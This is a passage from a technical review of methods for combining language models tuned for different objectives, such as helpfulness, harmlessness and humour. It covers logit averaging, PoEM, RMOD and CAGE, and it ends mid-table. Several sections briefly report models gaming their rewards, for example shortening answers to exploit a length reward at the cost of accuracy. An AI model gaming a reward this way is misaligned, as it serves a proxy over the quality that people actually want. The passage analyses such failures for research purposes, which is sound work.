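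Retraining did better in two other tests. Shi and colleagues tuned three copies of an assistant, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat parameter averaging on each pair of objectives, but it fell behind retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. They also used DPO to tune one copy of Alpaca-7B on judgements of which answer was better and another on judgements of which was safer. MOD again generally beat parameter averaging, but it did slightly worse than MODPO, a retraining method that adds one specialist's log-ratio to the DPO loss for the other objective.

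#### The 12.8% gain

The main result Shi and colleagues report is a 12.8% gain over parameter averaging when all three assistant objectives have equal weight. The table shows the underlying scores, with the mean of the three rewards in the last column.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
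| Tuned for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The gain is the difference between 0.44 and 0.39. As a percentage it means little, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The humour model alone has a higher mean reward than either combination, and picking one of the three specialists at random for each prompt would score 0.41. The combinations are more balanced, since they are the only models in the table with no negative score. They may also stay closer to the reference model, which the mean reward does not measure.

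MOD had the higher weighted reward at seven of the ten weightings that mixed all three objectives. Parameter averaging did better at the other three, which gave helpfulness a weight of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. At all ten weightings, parameter averaging scored higher than MOD on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness and humour. The two methods therefore favour different objectives when given the same weights, and a comparison at only one weighting partly measures that difference.

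#### Imperfectly tuned components

Shi and colleagues also tested models whose training they had stopped early. They tuned three copies of Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, using DPO with four different penalties for departing from the reference model. The table gives the average score over five qualities, with equal weights on the three models.

| Penalty | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single model |
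|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 59.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 59.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 56.9 |

MOD beat parameter averaging with every penalty, but it beat the best single model with only two. MOD also beat parameter averaging in Lin and colleagues' later tests on helpfulness and harmlessness.

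None of these experiments measured how far MOD's answers moved from the reference model. Shi and colleagues explain that MOD always picks the top-scoring token, so there is no sampling distribution from which to compute a KL divergence. They give example answers instead. MOD also accepts negative weights, which could reverse a model's safety tuning.

### Why averaging parameters has no such guarantee

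Parameter averaging can have a guarantee like that of logit averaging only if the best parameters for a weighted objective are a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that this condition can fail for the usual KL penalty and for most of the alternatives.

Their counterexample for the KL penalty is a two-layer network with three possible responses. The reference model gives the responses equal probability, β = 1, and reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others. The optimal model for reward i therefore has a logit of 1 for response i and 0 for the others. Each specialist produces its logit of 1 through its own hidden unit, with one parameter equal to 1 in each layer.

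Suppose a user wants weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Averaging the logits gives exactly these values, which are correct. Averaging the parameters multiplies both layers by the weight, so the logits are the squares of the weights: 0, 1/9 and 4/9. This makes the preferences for the second and third responses over the first too weak.

Choosing other averaging weights λ_i doesn't help. The squares λ_i² would have to equal t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t, since adding a constant to all logits has no effect. The weights would then add up to at least 1.39, but they must add up to 1.

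The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. If the tuned models differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits. Even when a good average exists, the right averaging weights may differ from the user's weights, and the method provides no way to find the right ones.

Parameter averaging also depends on which weights each network uses to produce its behaviour. An attention layer uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two T5 models. Parameter averaging then gave noticeably worse trade-offs, while logit averaging was unaffected because it uses only the outputs. The example is artificial, since two models tuned from the same starting point would rarely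 differ in this way.

### Combining models of different sizes

Logit averaging can also combine models whose parameters don't match. Shi and colleagues combined three models from the TÜLU 2 family: a 7B model fine-tuned for coding, a 13B model tuned for safety and a 13B model tuned on general feedback. The weights in the table follow that order.

| Model or weights | Coding | Arithmetic | Hard reasoning | Toxicity (lower is better) |
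|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 7B | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety, 13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General feedback, 13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues report that their best combination reduced toxicity to nearly zero and improved the other three scores by 7.9% to 33.3%. These figures compare the last row with the coding model alone. The 33.3% is the rise in the arithmetic score from 33 to 44, which is still below the scores of both 13B models. The safety model's toxicity was already zero. However, the combination scores higher than every component on hard reasoning and coding.

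With equal weights, the combination of all three models did well on reasoning and toxicity but scored 21.95 on coding, lower than any of the three alone. It lost the coding model's skill, even though that model had a third of the weight, when the other two models lacked the skill. With equal weights on only the coding and safety models, the combination scored 36.6 on coding and 56.4 on hard reasoning. A developer therefore can't predict the combination's score on a skill by interpolating between the components' scores.

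The theory gives little guidance here, because the three models did not start from the same reference model and the coding model was trained to imitate examples rather than to maximize a reward.

### Predicting what training would produce

*PoEM*, which Hamidieh and colleagues published in September 2026, uses several models tuned for different rewards to predict what training on a new reward function would produce. The method fits a weight for each tuned model and combines the models token by token with the density-ratio rule. To check the predictions, Hamidieh and colleagues also trained a model directly on each new reward and compared it with the combination.

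#### Fitting the weights

If the new reward is a known weighted sum of the old ones, the developer already has the weights. Otherwise PoEM estimates them from a calibration set, which contains several responses to each of a number of prompts. The new reward function scores every response, and the tuned models supply their log-ratios φ_i = log(π_i/π_ref). PoEM chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_{x,y} [ r̃(x, y) − β Σ_i w_i φ̃_i(x, y) ]² + λ Σ_i w_i².

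A tilde means that the average over all responses to the same prompt has been subtracted, which removes the constant that neither rewards nor log-ratios determine. The last term, a ridge penalty, keeps the weights from growing large when two models' log-ratios are too similar to separate. If the original reward functions are available, the developer can use their scores in place of βφ_i.

The new reward function scores only the calibration set, whereas in training it would score every response the model generates. About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323 prompts. With only 25 prompts, the combination achieved noticeably less of the reward gain from direct training.

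#### The coverage score

A weighted sum of log-ratios may be unable to express the new reward. The coverage score measures this on calibration prompts that PoEM left out when fitting the weights:

coverage = 1 − Σ [ r̃ − β Σ_i w_i φ̃_i ]² / Σ r̃².

It is 1 if the log-ratios reproduce the reward exactly and 0 if they explain none of its variation between responses.

The three-token example shows how coverage depends on the available models. Relative to the reference model, helpfulness tuning multiplied the tokens' probabilities by 1, 2 and 4, and harmlessness tuning multiplied them by 1, 2 and 0.25. Suppose a new reward is higher for token 2 and equal for the other two, and the calibration set contains each token once. The helpfulness model alone has zero coverage, because its log-ratio rises in equal steps from token 1 to token 3 and so is uncorrelated with the new reward. Adding the harmlessness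 model raises coverage to 1, because the sum of the two log-ratios is also higher for token 2 and equal for the other two.

Coverage has a direct connection to the error of the combination. Write δ for the part of the new reward that the weighted log-ratios miss. The ideal model for the new reward is then the response-level combination with each probability multiplied by exp(δ/β), and normalised. Hamidieh and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the combination from this ideal model is approximately

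Var(δ) / (2β²),

where the variance is over the combination's own responses to a prompt. If δ has a standard deviation of 0.05 and β = 0.1, the divergence is about 0.125.

The approximation works only if δ stays small for every response the combination might write. A rare response that exploits a flaw in the new reward could have a very large δ. If the calibration set contains no such response, coverage can look excellent even if the ideal model writes it all the time.

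#### The strength factor

Weakly correlated log-ratios partly cancel when averaged, and this shrinkage can be correct. If the rewards are also weakly correlated, their average varies less than each reward does, so a model tuned on the average with the same β should move less from the reference model.

The shrinkage becomes an error when the training method ignores the size of the reward. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and commonly divides the differences by their standard deviation. DPO uses only which of two responses was preferred. With either method, the plain combination is weaker than a model trained on the averaged reward.

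To correct this, Hamidieh and colleagues multiply the combined log-ratio by the strength factor

γ = √( Σ_i |w_i| G_ii / Σ_{i,j} w_i w_j G_ij ),

where G_ij is the sum of φ̃_i φ̃_j over responses from the reference model, and the absolute values of the weights add up to one. The numerator is the average squared size of the separate log-ratios, and the denominator is the squared size of their weighted sum. For identical models γ is 1. For four uncorrelated models of equal size and weight, it is 2.

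The factor γ needs no training and no further reward scores. When γ is above 1, however, the weights no longer sum to one, so the developer also has to run the reference model. PPO with the KL penalty in the reward keeps the reward's scale, and Hamidieh and colleagues leave γ at 1 for models tuned this way.

#### Results on combined rewards

The PoEM experiments used four sets of models, all tuned from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. In two sets, each model was trained with GRPO or DPO on one of 20 rule-based rewards, such as readability or vocabulary diversity. The other two sets used PPO with learned reward models. One had four general reward models, and the other had one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each combined reward mixed between 2 and 16 of the original rewards.

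In the table, the reward error is the gap between the combination's gain in reward and the directly trained model's gain, as a fraction of the directly trained model's gain. The relative distance is the KL divergence of the directly trained model from the combination, divided by its KL divergence from the reference model. A value below 1 means the combination predicts the directly trained model better than the reference model does. All figures except the counts are medians.

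| Component models | Reward error, known weights | Reward error, fitted weights | Relative distance | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards, GRPO | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| Rule-based rewards, DPO | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| General reward models, PPO | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

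The PPO combinations recovered 78% to 108% of the directly trained model's gain in reward. With the strength factor, the GRPO and DPO combinations recovered 83% to 100%. Without it, they recovered less, especially when the target mixed four or more rewards.

Training varies from run to run, so it would be unfair to expect the combination to have zero error. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated some of the direct training with a different random seed. The second runs had a median reward error of 0.12 with GRPO and 0.17 with DPO. On the nine targets for which they repeated GRPO training, the combination and the second run had the same median error, but the second run was closer on six.

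Combinations of DPO models failed most clearly. They earned about the right reward, but on 19 of 32 targets the untouched reference model was closer to the directly trained model than the combination was. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the cause is offline training, since DPO learned from a fixed set of responses and never from text the tuned model wrote. This may not matter to a developer who only wants the reward, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to preview side effects that the reward does not measure.

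The GRPO results also warrant some caution. The single model with the largest weight received a reward about as accurate as the whole combination's, perhaps because some targets gave one reward more than 80% of the weight. For both rule-based sets, the evaluation used only 30 prompts and answers of up to 96 tokens.

#### Mathematics and tool use

The mathematics test shows more directly whether a combination balances two rewards as training on both would. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one model to give correct answers and another to give short ones, then combined them to predict the behavior of three models trained on different mixtures of the two rewards. On 500 competition-style problems, the combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's in all three cases, and its average answer length was within 15 tokens. The better of the two single-reward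 models differed by up to 10 points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length.

For the two mixtures that gave length at least half of the weight, the combination's probabilities were closer to the directly trained model's than a second training run's were. Comparing only the rewards would have hidden much of this success, because at these weights the specialist for short answers also earned most of the combined reward, but with lower accuracy.

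Results were more mixed in a test on calling software tools with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One specialist had been trained to make correct calls and the other to keep its reasoning before each call short. Without the strength factor, the combination matched the reward of direct training at the three larger weights on brevity, but at the two largest its reasoning was even shorter than the directly trained model's. Rescaling with the strength factor brought the combination's probabilities closer to the directly trained model's than either specialist's were, but reduced its reward somewhat.

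#### How much the token-level shortcut costs

Hamidieh and colleagues also measured how far PoEM's token-level rule departs from the response-level combination, using three combined rewards for the GRPO models. They drew 64 answers to each of 16 prompts and used importance sampling to correct the sample towards the response-level combination.

The two distributions differed by a KL divergence of 0.6 to 2.7 per answer, but correcting the difference changed the combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations and moved the result further from the directly trained model in all six settings tested. On these models, imperfect tuning evidently matters more than the agreement factor that the token-level rule leaves out. The answers had at most 96 tokens and the rewards measured features of style, so leaving out this factor could still hurt results for long answers or for objectives that start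 to conflict late in a response.

#### Rewards that no component was trained on

The density-ratio rule gives no guarantee for a reward that is not a weighted sum of the old ones. PoEM can still work if the existing models already contain the changes that training on the new reward would produce. Some evidence supports this. Among the 20 GRPO models, the log-ratios varied in about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. For ten models tuned on very different reward models, the other nine log-ratios explained a median of 88% of each model's log-ratio, while the other nine rewards explained 50% of its reward.

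Hamidieh and colleagues made 50 predictions, each time holding out one model and predicting it from the rest of its set. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was also no closer to the held-out model than the reference model was. Three of the 23 high-coverage predictions failed, compared with 15 of the 27 low-coverage ones. All three high-coverage failures involved DPO models. The standard is lenient because success on either measure is enough. Six of the nine high-coverage DPO predictions passed, but only three were closer to the held-out model than the reference model was.

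| Component models | Gain recovered, high coverage | Gain recovered, low coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards, GRPO | 55% | 22% |
| Rule-based rewards, DPO | 69% | 29% |
| Ten diverse reward models, PPO | 60% | 43% |

Even with high coverage, these predictions were much less accurate than those for combined rewards. Increasing the strength factor did not fix the low-coverage predictions, because it pushes the model further in the directions it already has without adding the missing one.

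Coverage ranks rewards within one set of models, but the same score can mean different things in different sets. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a score above 0.3 as high for the rule-based rewards. All ten diverse reward models scored below 0.3 on the version of the score used for them, so the researchers split that set at its median instead. The four general reward models had near-zero coverage, but the predictions still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain because those reward models largely agree with one another.

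The most practical test combined models trained on reward models that require less compute to approximate the result of training on a large one with eight billion parameters. Combining five models trained on smaller reward models from the same family recovered all of the gain from direct training. On 325 of 347 prompts, the result was closer to the directly trained model than a second training run was. Combining nine models trained on other groups' reward models recovered 60% of the gain, less than the 70% that best-of-16 sampling achieved with the large reward model. The language model had only 0.6 billion parameters in both cases, and Hamidieh and colleagues list larger models and longer training as untested.

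### Evidence from reasoning models and larger models

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares logit combination with mixed-reward training on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Its method, PRISM, uses one shared language model with a learned prefix for each reward. At each token, PRISM adds the weighted logits from these prefixes and subtracts a small multiple of the logits from another prefix trained to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards.

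The table shows results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The rewards were for correct answers and for following a required format. For training on mixed rewards, the table shows the best result from any of three methods on each measure.

| Model | Accuracy, mixed rewards | Accuracy, PRISM | Correct format, mixed rewards | Correct format, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 30.8% | 33.0% | 27.7% | 81.3% |
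| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.0% | 29.2% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.9% | 31.9% | 88.0% | 88.2% |

PRISM did at least as well as mixed-reward training everywhere, but its large gains are in format. Liang and colleagues also report an overall score, on which PRISM leads by 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the averages behind that score doesn't match its components, and correcting it reduces the lead to 2.6 points. PRISM scored slightly higher than mixed-reward training on both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three test sets.

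These results do not carry over directly to models that different groups have tuned separately. PRISM trains its components together, on responses generated from their combination. When Liang and colleagues generated the training responses from each component alone, accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell from 36.2% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for the best mixed-reward method.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) provides evidence on parameter averaging for a much larger model, a reasoning model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They trained one specialist for correct and well-reasoned mathematics and another for conciseness, and tested the resulting models on competition problems. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement over the starting model remained in the unified models.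 They did not test combining the specialists' predictions at inference time.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging, 1 : 1 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| Parameter averaging, 2 : 1 for correctness | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Training on combined rewards, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
| Training on combined rewards, 25 : 1 : 1 for correctness | −32% | −2% | 91% |
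| Distillation from the specialists | 103% | 103% | 47% |

The accuracy percentages are uncertain by about 14 points or more, because the specialist improved accuracy only from 71.1% to 74.4%. Parameter averaging also kept less with more specialists, retaining about 31% of the accuracy gain with four.

The distillation method, which gives the best result, uses logit averaging only during training. It trains a single model on its own answers. For each answer, it finds the most important objective that the answer fails and uses the specialist for that objective as the teacher. The target at each token is a logit average, weighted 0.9 on the specialist and 0.1 on the model in training. The method adjusts this target if it would work against a more important objective.

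Training on the combined rewards with equal weights shortened the model's answers from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered its accuracy from 71.1% to 55.9%. Jang and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting the length reward at the expense of the mathematics. For a developer, matching direct training is therefore only as useful as the weighted reward. In this case, a combination that exactly matched the trained model would have given worse answers than a simple average of the specialists' parameters.

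## Choosing the weights and handling conflict between objectives

Giving helpfulness and harmlessness weights of 0.5 each usually doesn't make them count equally, because an objective's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between responses. Karmakar and colleagues prove that when a decoder ranks candidates by a weighted sum of scores, each objective's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores.

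### What a weight of one half means

The same applies to tuned models, whose log-ratios act as scores. Suppose a helpfulness model's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 6 across typical responses, and a harmlessness model's have a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying by the weights gives

equal weights: 0.5 × 6 = 3 for helpfulness, 0.5 × 2 = 1 for harmlessness;

adjusted weights: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for helpfulness, 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for harmlessness.

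With equal weights, helpfulness has three times the influence of the other objective. Weights of 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for the other objective balance their influence but weaken the overall effect of the tuning. If the log-ratios are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their weighted sum falls from 3.2 to 2.1, so the combined model stays closer to the reference model.

A model's log-ratios may be large because its reward has a wide numerical range, its KL penalty was weak or its objective was easy to learn. *GDPO* (2026) describes how a model trained on several rewards at once often concentrates on an easy objective, whatever the weights. If a developer tunes separate models instead, the one with the easy objective may move further from the reference model and so dominate the average.

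The usual remedy for objectives scored on different scales is to divide each objective's scores by their standard deviation, but the developer has to decide which responses to measure it on. Karmakar and colleagues use the candidates at the current step. They prove that this changes the weights needed for a given trade-off but not which trade-offs are reachable. The drawback is that each objective's scores get the same spread on every prompt, even when the candidates barely differ on that objective. If a user asks for a soup recipe, all the candidates are about equally harmless, and normalising magnifies tiny differences in harmlessness until they count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

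*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on the starting model's responses before reinforcement learning, and keeps them fixed. Fixed values seem preferable for combining models too, because harmlessness then counts for little on safe prompts and a lot on dangerous ones. Lee and colleagues also tried rescaling each reward by its range. This produced trade-offs close to those of their own training method, but the developer has to know the range in advance.

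Even with equal weights and equal spreads, objectives that agree with one another have more influence on the total. Suppose helpfulness and humour scores have a correlation of 0.8, and harmlessness scores are uncorrelated with both. The equally weighted total then has a correlation of 0.84 with both helpfulness and humour, but only 0.47 with harmlessness.

### Fitting the weights to data

A developer who can check some answers against a true standard can fit the weights instead of choosing them. Wang and colleagues do this for what they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool,

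π_ω(y | x) ∝ Π_i p_i(y | x)^{ω_i},

where each p_i is either a language model or the distribution proportional to exp(r_i) for a reward model. The weights ω_i can be any real numbers. The fitting algorithm works as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw several responses from one of the language models.
2. Record each response's true reward and the score that every component gives it.
3. Starting with all weights at one, compute how likely soft best-of-N would be to select each response, and from this the average true reward of the selected responses.
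4. Adjust the weights by gradient ascent to raise this average, minus a penalty λ Σ_i ω_i², and return to step 3.

The models generate text only once, because changing the weights changes only the selection probabilities. If a component always gives the right answer its highest score, a larger weight on it always raises the average, so the penalty is needed to stop the weights from growing without limit. PoEM's regression instead fits weights that reproduce a reward's scores.

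Wang and colleagues designed the method to limit the damage from a flawed reward. To test this, they paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, with an artificial reward model that favoured wrong answers at a rate they could set. They fitted the two weights on 200 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA and tested them on 4,041 others.

LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most likely answer. Combining it with a reward model using fitted weights generally did better than either model alone. With only non-negative weights, accuracy fell back to about LLaVA's own as the reward model got worse. With negative weights allowed, accuracy rose again for reward models that were right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, because a negative weight treats such a model's choice as evidence against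 that answer.

A small set of checked answers can therefore show how far to trust a reward. But this is an easy case of over-optimisation, because with at most five possible answers the pool can't contain unusual responses that exploit the reward model. Fitting would not protect against an exploit that never appears among the calibration responses, and it requires a true reward. Multiple-choice questions provide one, but a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness has one only if people label responses for overall quality.

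### Correlated errors

The best weights also depend on whether the components make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues model questions with two possible answers and assume that the components' log-odds L_i for the right answer are jointly normal. The pool gives the right answer the higher probability when Σ_i ω_i L_i is positive, so its accuracy is Φ(μ/σ), where μ and σ are the sum's mean and standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

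Suppose there are m equally good components, whose log-odds have mean 1, variance σ² and pairwise correlation η. Equal weights are then best. The sum of the log-odds has mean m and variance σ²m(1 + η(m − 1)), so its squared mean divided by its variance is

m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))).

The accuracy is Φ of the square root of this number. With σ = 1, four uncorrelated components give 4/1 = 4, for an accuracy of 97.7%. Four components with correlation η = 0.5 give 4/2.5 = 1.6, for an accuracy of 89.7%, which is equivalent to having 1.6 independent components.

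When the components are not equally good, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ holds the components' mean log-odds and Σ is their covariance matrix. A component can have a negative weight even if it does better than chance. Suppose two components have mean log-odds of 1 and 0.2, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are in the ratio 3 to −1, because subtracting some of the weaker component removes part of the error it shares with the stronger one. These weights give an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 84.1% for the stronger component alone and 75.6% for equal weights.

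#### A test on arithmetic problems

Wang and colleagues also pooled four small language models on GSM8K. One model generated up to 200 candidate answers per problem, and all four scored them by log-probability per token. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over different numbers of candidates. The pools pick the highest-scoring candidate. The last column shows the most accurate of several best-of-N baselines, which use either one model's score or the unweighted sum of the models' scores.

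| Model writing the answers | One answer | All weights one | Fitted weights | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

For the three weaker writers, fitting the weights raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points over setting every weight to one, but by at most 3.4 points over the best baseline. Accuracy with fitted weights also rose more steadily than the baselines' as the number of candidates grew, which suggests less over-optimisation. But no pool with a weaker writer matched the accuracy of a single answer from Phi.

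The fitted weights depended heavily on which model generated the answers. When Qwen2 generated them, the weights were 35.0 for Phi, 1.9 for Qwen3, −2.4 for Qwen2 and −9.4 for Gemma. When Phi generated them, all four weights were between 4.7 and 8.8. A fitted weight is therefore not a general measure of a model's quality, and a developer who changes the generating model should fit the weights again.

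The formula Σ⁻¹μ gives the weights directly, where μ and Σ are the estimated means and covariances of the score differences between right and wrong answers. These weights reached 62.9% when Qwen2 generated the answers, compared with 57.2% for weights that ignored correlations. With Gemma they reached only 43.4%, slightly below the score from generating a single answer, probably because the estimated covariance matrix was nearly impossible to invert reliably.

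#### How common shared errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Models tuned from one reference model have the same developer and base architecture, so they probably share many factual errors that averaging their logits cannot remove.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) concludes that picking the most accurate models is best only if their errors are independent. Otherwise, a more varied set with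 lower average accuracy can do better.

Reward models have the same problem, and searching for high scores makes it worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies J reward models that are all meant to measure the same quality. If their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. This is the same correction as in Wang and colleagues' formula.

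If each model's errors are normal with variance 1, the average score overrates the highest-scoring of K candidates by at most √(2 log K / J_eff) in expectation, where J_eff is the effective number of independent models. For four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, this bound is 1.86 with 16 candidates. If the errors are independent, the bound doesn't reach 1.86 until there are 1,024 candidates.

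Comparing reward models can't reveal an error they all share, because it looks exactly like real quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. The same applies across objectives. If the helpfulness and harmlessness models both overrate long answers by the same amount, so does their weighted average, whatever the weights.

### Protecting the worst-scoring objective

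Even with well-calibrated scores, the response with the highest weighted sum can do badly on one objective. With equal weights, a response that scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness beats one that scores 4 on both. Changing the weights doesn't always help. If three candidates score (4, 1), (2.4, 2.4) and (1, 4), the balanced one never ranks first, because its weighted sum is 2.4 for any weights that add up to 1, while one of the others always reaches at least 2.5.

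Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), the method of Son and colleagues, needs no weights from the user. For each block of text, it looks for the policy π that solves

max_π min_w { λ Σ_g w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where V_g(π) is the average value function for objective g over blocks drawn from π, λ sets the strength of the guidance, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Son and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make the result as bad as possible. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the objective with the lowest value, so the policy has to raise that value.

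The expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. For fixed weights, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(λ Σ_g w_g V_g). Substituting it leaves a problem in the weights alone:

w* = argmin_w log E[ exp(λ Σ_g w_g V_g(z)) ], with z drawn from π_ref.

This problem is convex and has only one variable per objective, so it is easy to solve. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same average value, and those with zero weight have an equal or higher average.

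Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two blocks. The first has values of 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the second has 0 and 2. At λ = 1, equal weights give the first block a probability of 62%, so the average values are 1.87 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness. The worst-case weights are 0.32 and 0.68, which lower that probability to 40% and make both averages 1.2. Each block still scores zero on one objective, so equal averages do not make any single response balanced.

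In practice, RMOD draws several blocks, starts with equal weights, adjusts the weights for a limited number of steps, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. Keeping the highest-valued block loses the balance that sampling would give. In the example, RMOD would always keep the second block.

Son and colleagues report that a small λ leaves the weights nearly equal and a large λ concentrates them on the worst objective. In the exact solution, however, as λ approaches zero, the policy stays at the reference model and all the weight goes to whichever objective scores lowest there. The reported weights are probably nearly equal because a small λ also makes the adjustment steps tiny.

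#### Tests with two to ten objectives

On helpfulness and harmlessness, the lower of RMOD's two rewards was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for blockwise selection with equal weights. When GPT-4o compared responses by their lower rating, RMOD won 59.1%, only 1.5 percentage points more than equal weights. Choosing among 16 whole responses by the helpfulness reward alone still won 58.5%. Choosing the response with the highest lower reward won only 52.6%, which Son and colleagues attribute to over-optimising the harmlessness reward model. Maximising the worst score is risky when that score comes from a flawed reward model, because the flaw then determines most of the choices.

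The second dataset, UltraFeedback, had five objectives: safety, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weights improved the other four but reduced safety, while RMOD raised the lowest reward and lowered the others less. When the researchers left out safety, the remaining objectives were mostly compatible, and RMOD scored higher than equal weights on all four. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from better search rather than resolving conflicts.

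In the largest test, the model wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations. The objectives were up to ten values, such as autonomy, justice and the right to life, and another model estimated how strongly each comment supported each value. RMOD consistently achieved a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, but both methods did worse with more objectives. Adding the values in reverse order lowered the result with two objectives, so the decline is partly due to a few difficult values.

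Son and colleagues also trained a model to imitate RMOD's answers. It won 57.9% of GPT-4o's comparisons while writing only one response per prompt.

### A game between objectives

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* borrows a model from economics in which several parties pay the same agent to act in their interest. In its method, CAGE, the objectives are the paying parties and the language model is the agent. Objective j has a reward q_j(v) for each of the 50 likeliest tokens and a weight w_j from the user. It offers an incentive y_j(v) between 0 and w_j q_j(v), and the language model responds with

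π(v) ∝ π_0(v) · exp(Y(v)/τ),

where π_0 is the frozen model, Y is the sum of the incentives and τ acts as the KL strength. Each objective chooses its incentives to maximise

Σ_v π(v) · [w_j q_j(v) − y_j(v)],

its expected reward minus its expected payment. In equilibrium, no objective can do better by changing only its own offer. The decoder finds the equilibrium by repeatedly solving each objective's problem with the other offers fixed, until the offers stop changing.

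Because each objective has to pay, it offers less than its full reward. Suppose τ = 1, the frozen model gives two tokens equal probability, and a single objective has a weighted reward of 4 for the first token and 0 for the second. Its best offer for the first token is 0.79, which raises that token's probability to 69%, whereas using the full reward would raise it to 98%. If a second objective has the same rewards, each offers only 0.47 because each benefits from the other's payment, and the probability rises only to 72%.

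The optimality theorem states that with J objectives, the equilibrium maximises

Σ_j w_j E_π[q_j] − Jτ · KL(π ‖ π_0) − J · c(π),

where c(π) = τ · max_v log[π_0(v)/π(v)] penalises the policy for the token whose probability it reduces most. CAGE therefore still maximises the user's weighted sum, with stronger penalties for departing from the frozen model, and guarantees no objective a minimum.

The factor J on the KL term appears to be a mistake, because the proof treats a term that depends on π as constant. In the example with two objectives, the theorem gives 69% instead of the correct 72%. The proof that an equilibrium exists counts both penalties only once, which would give 84%. Counting the KL term once and c(π) J times gives 72%.

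#### Comparison with GenARM and PARM

The main test balanced helpfulness and harmlessness for Alpaca models with seven and 65 billion parameters.

| Method | 7B: hypervolume | 7B: mean inner product | 65B: hypervolume | 65B: mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
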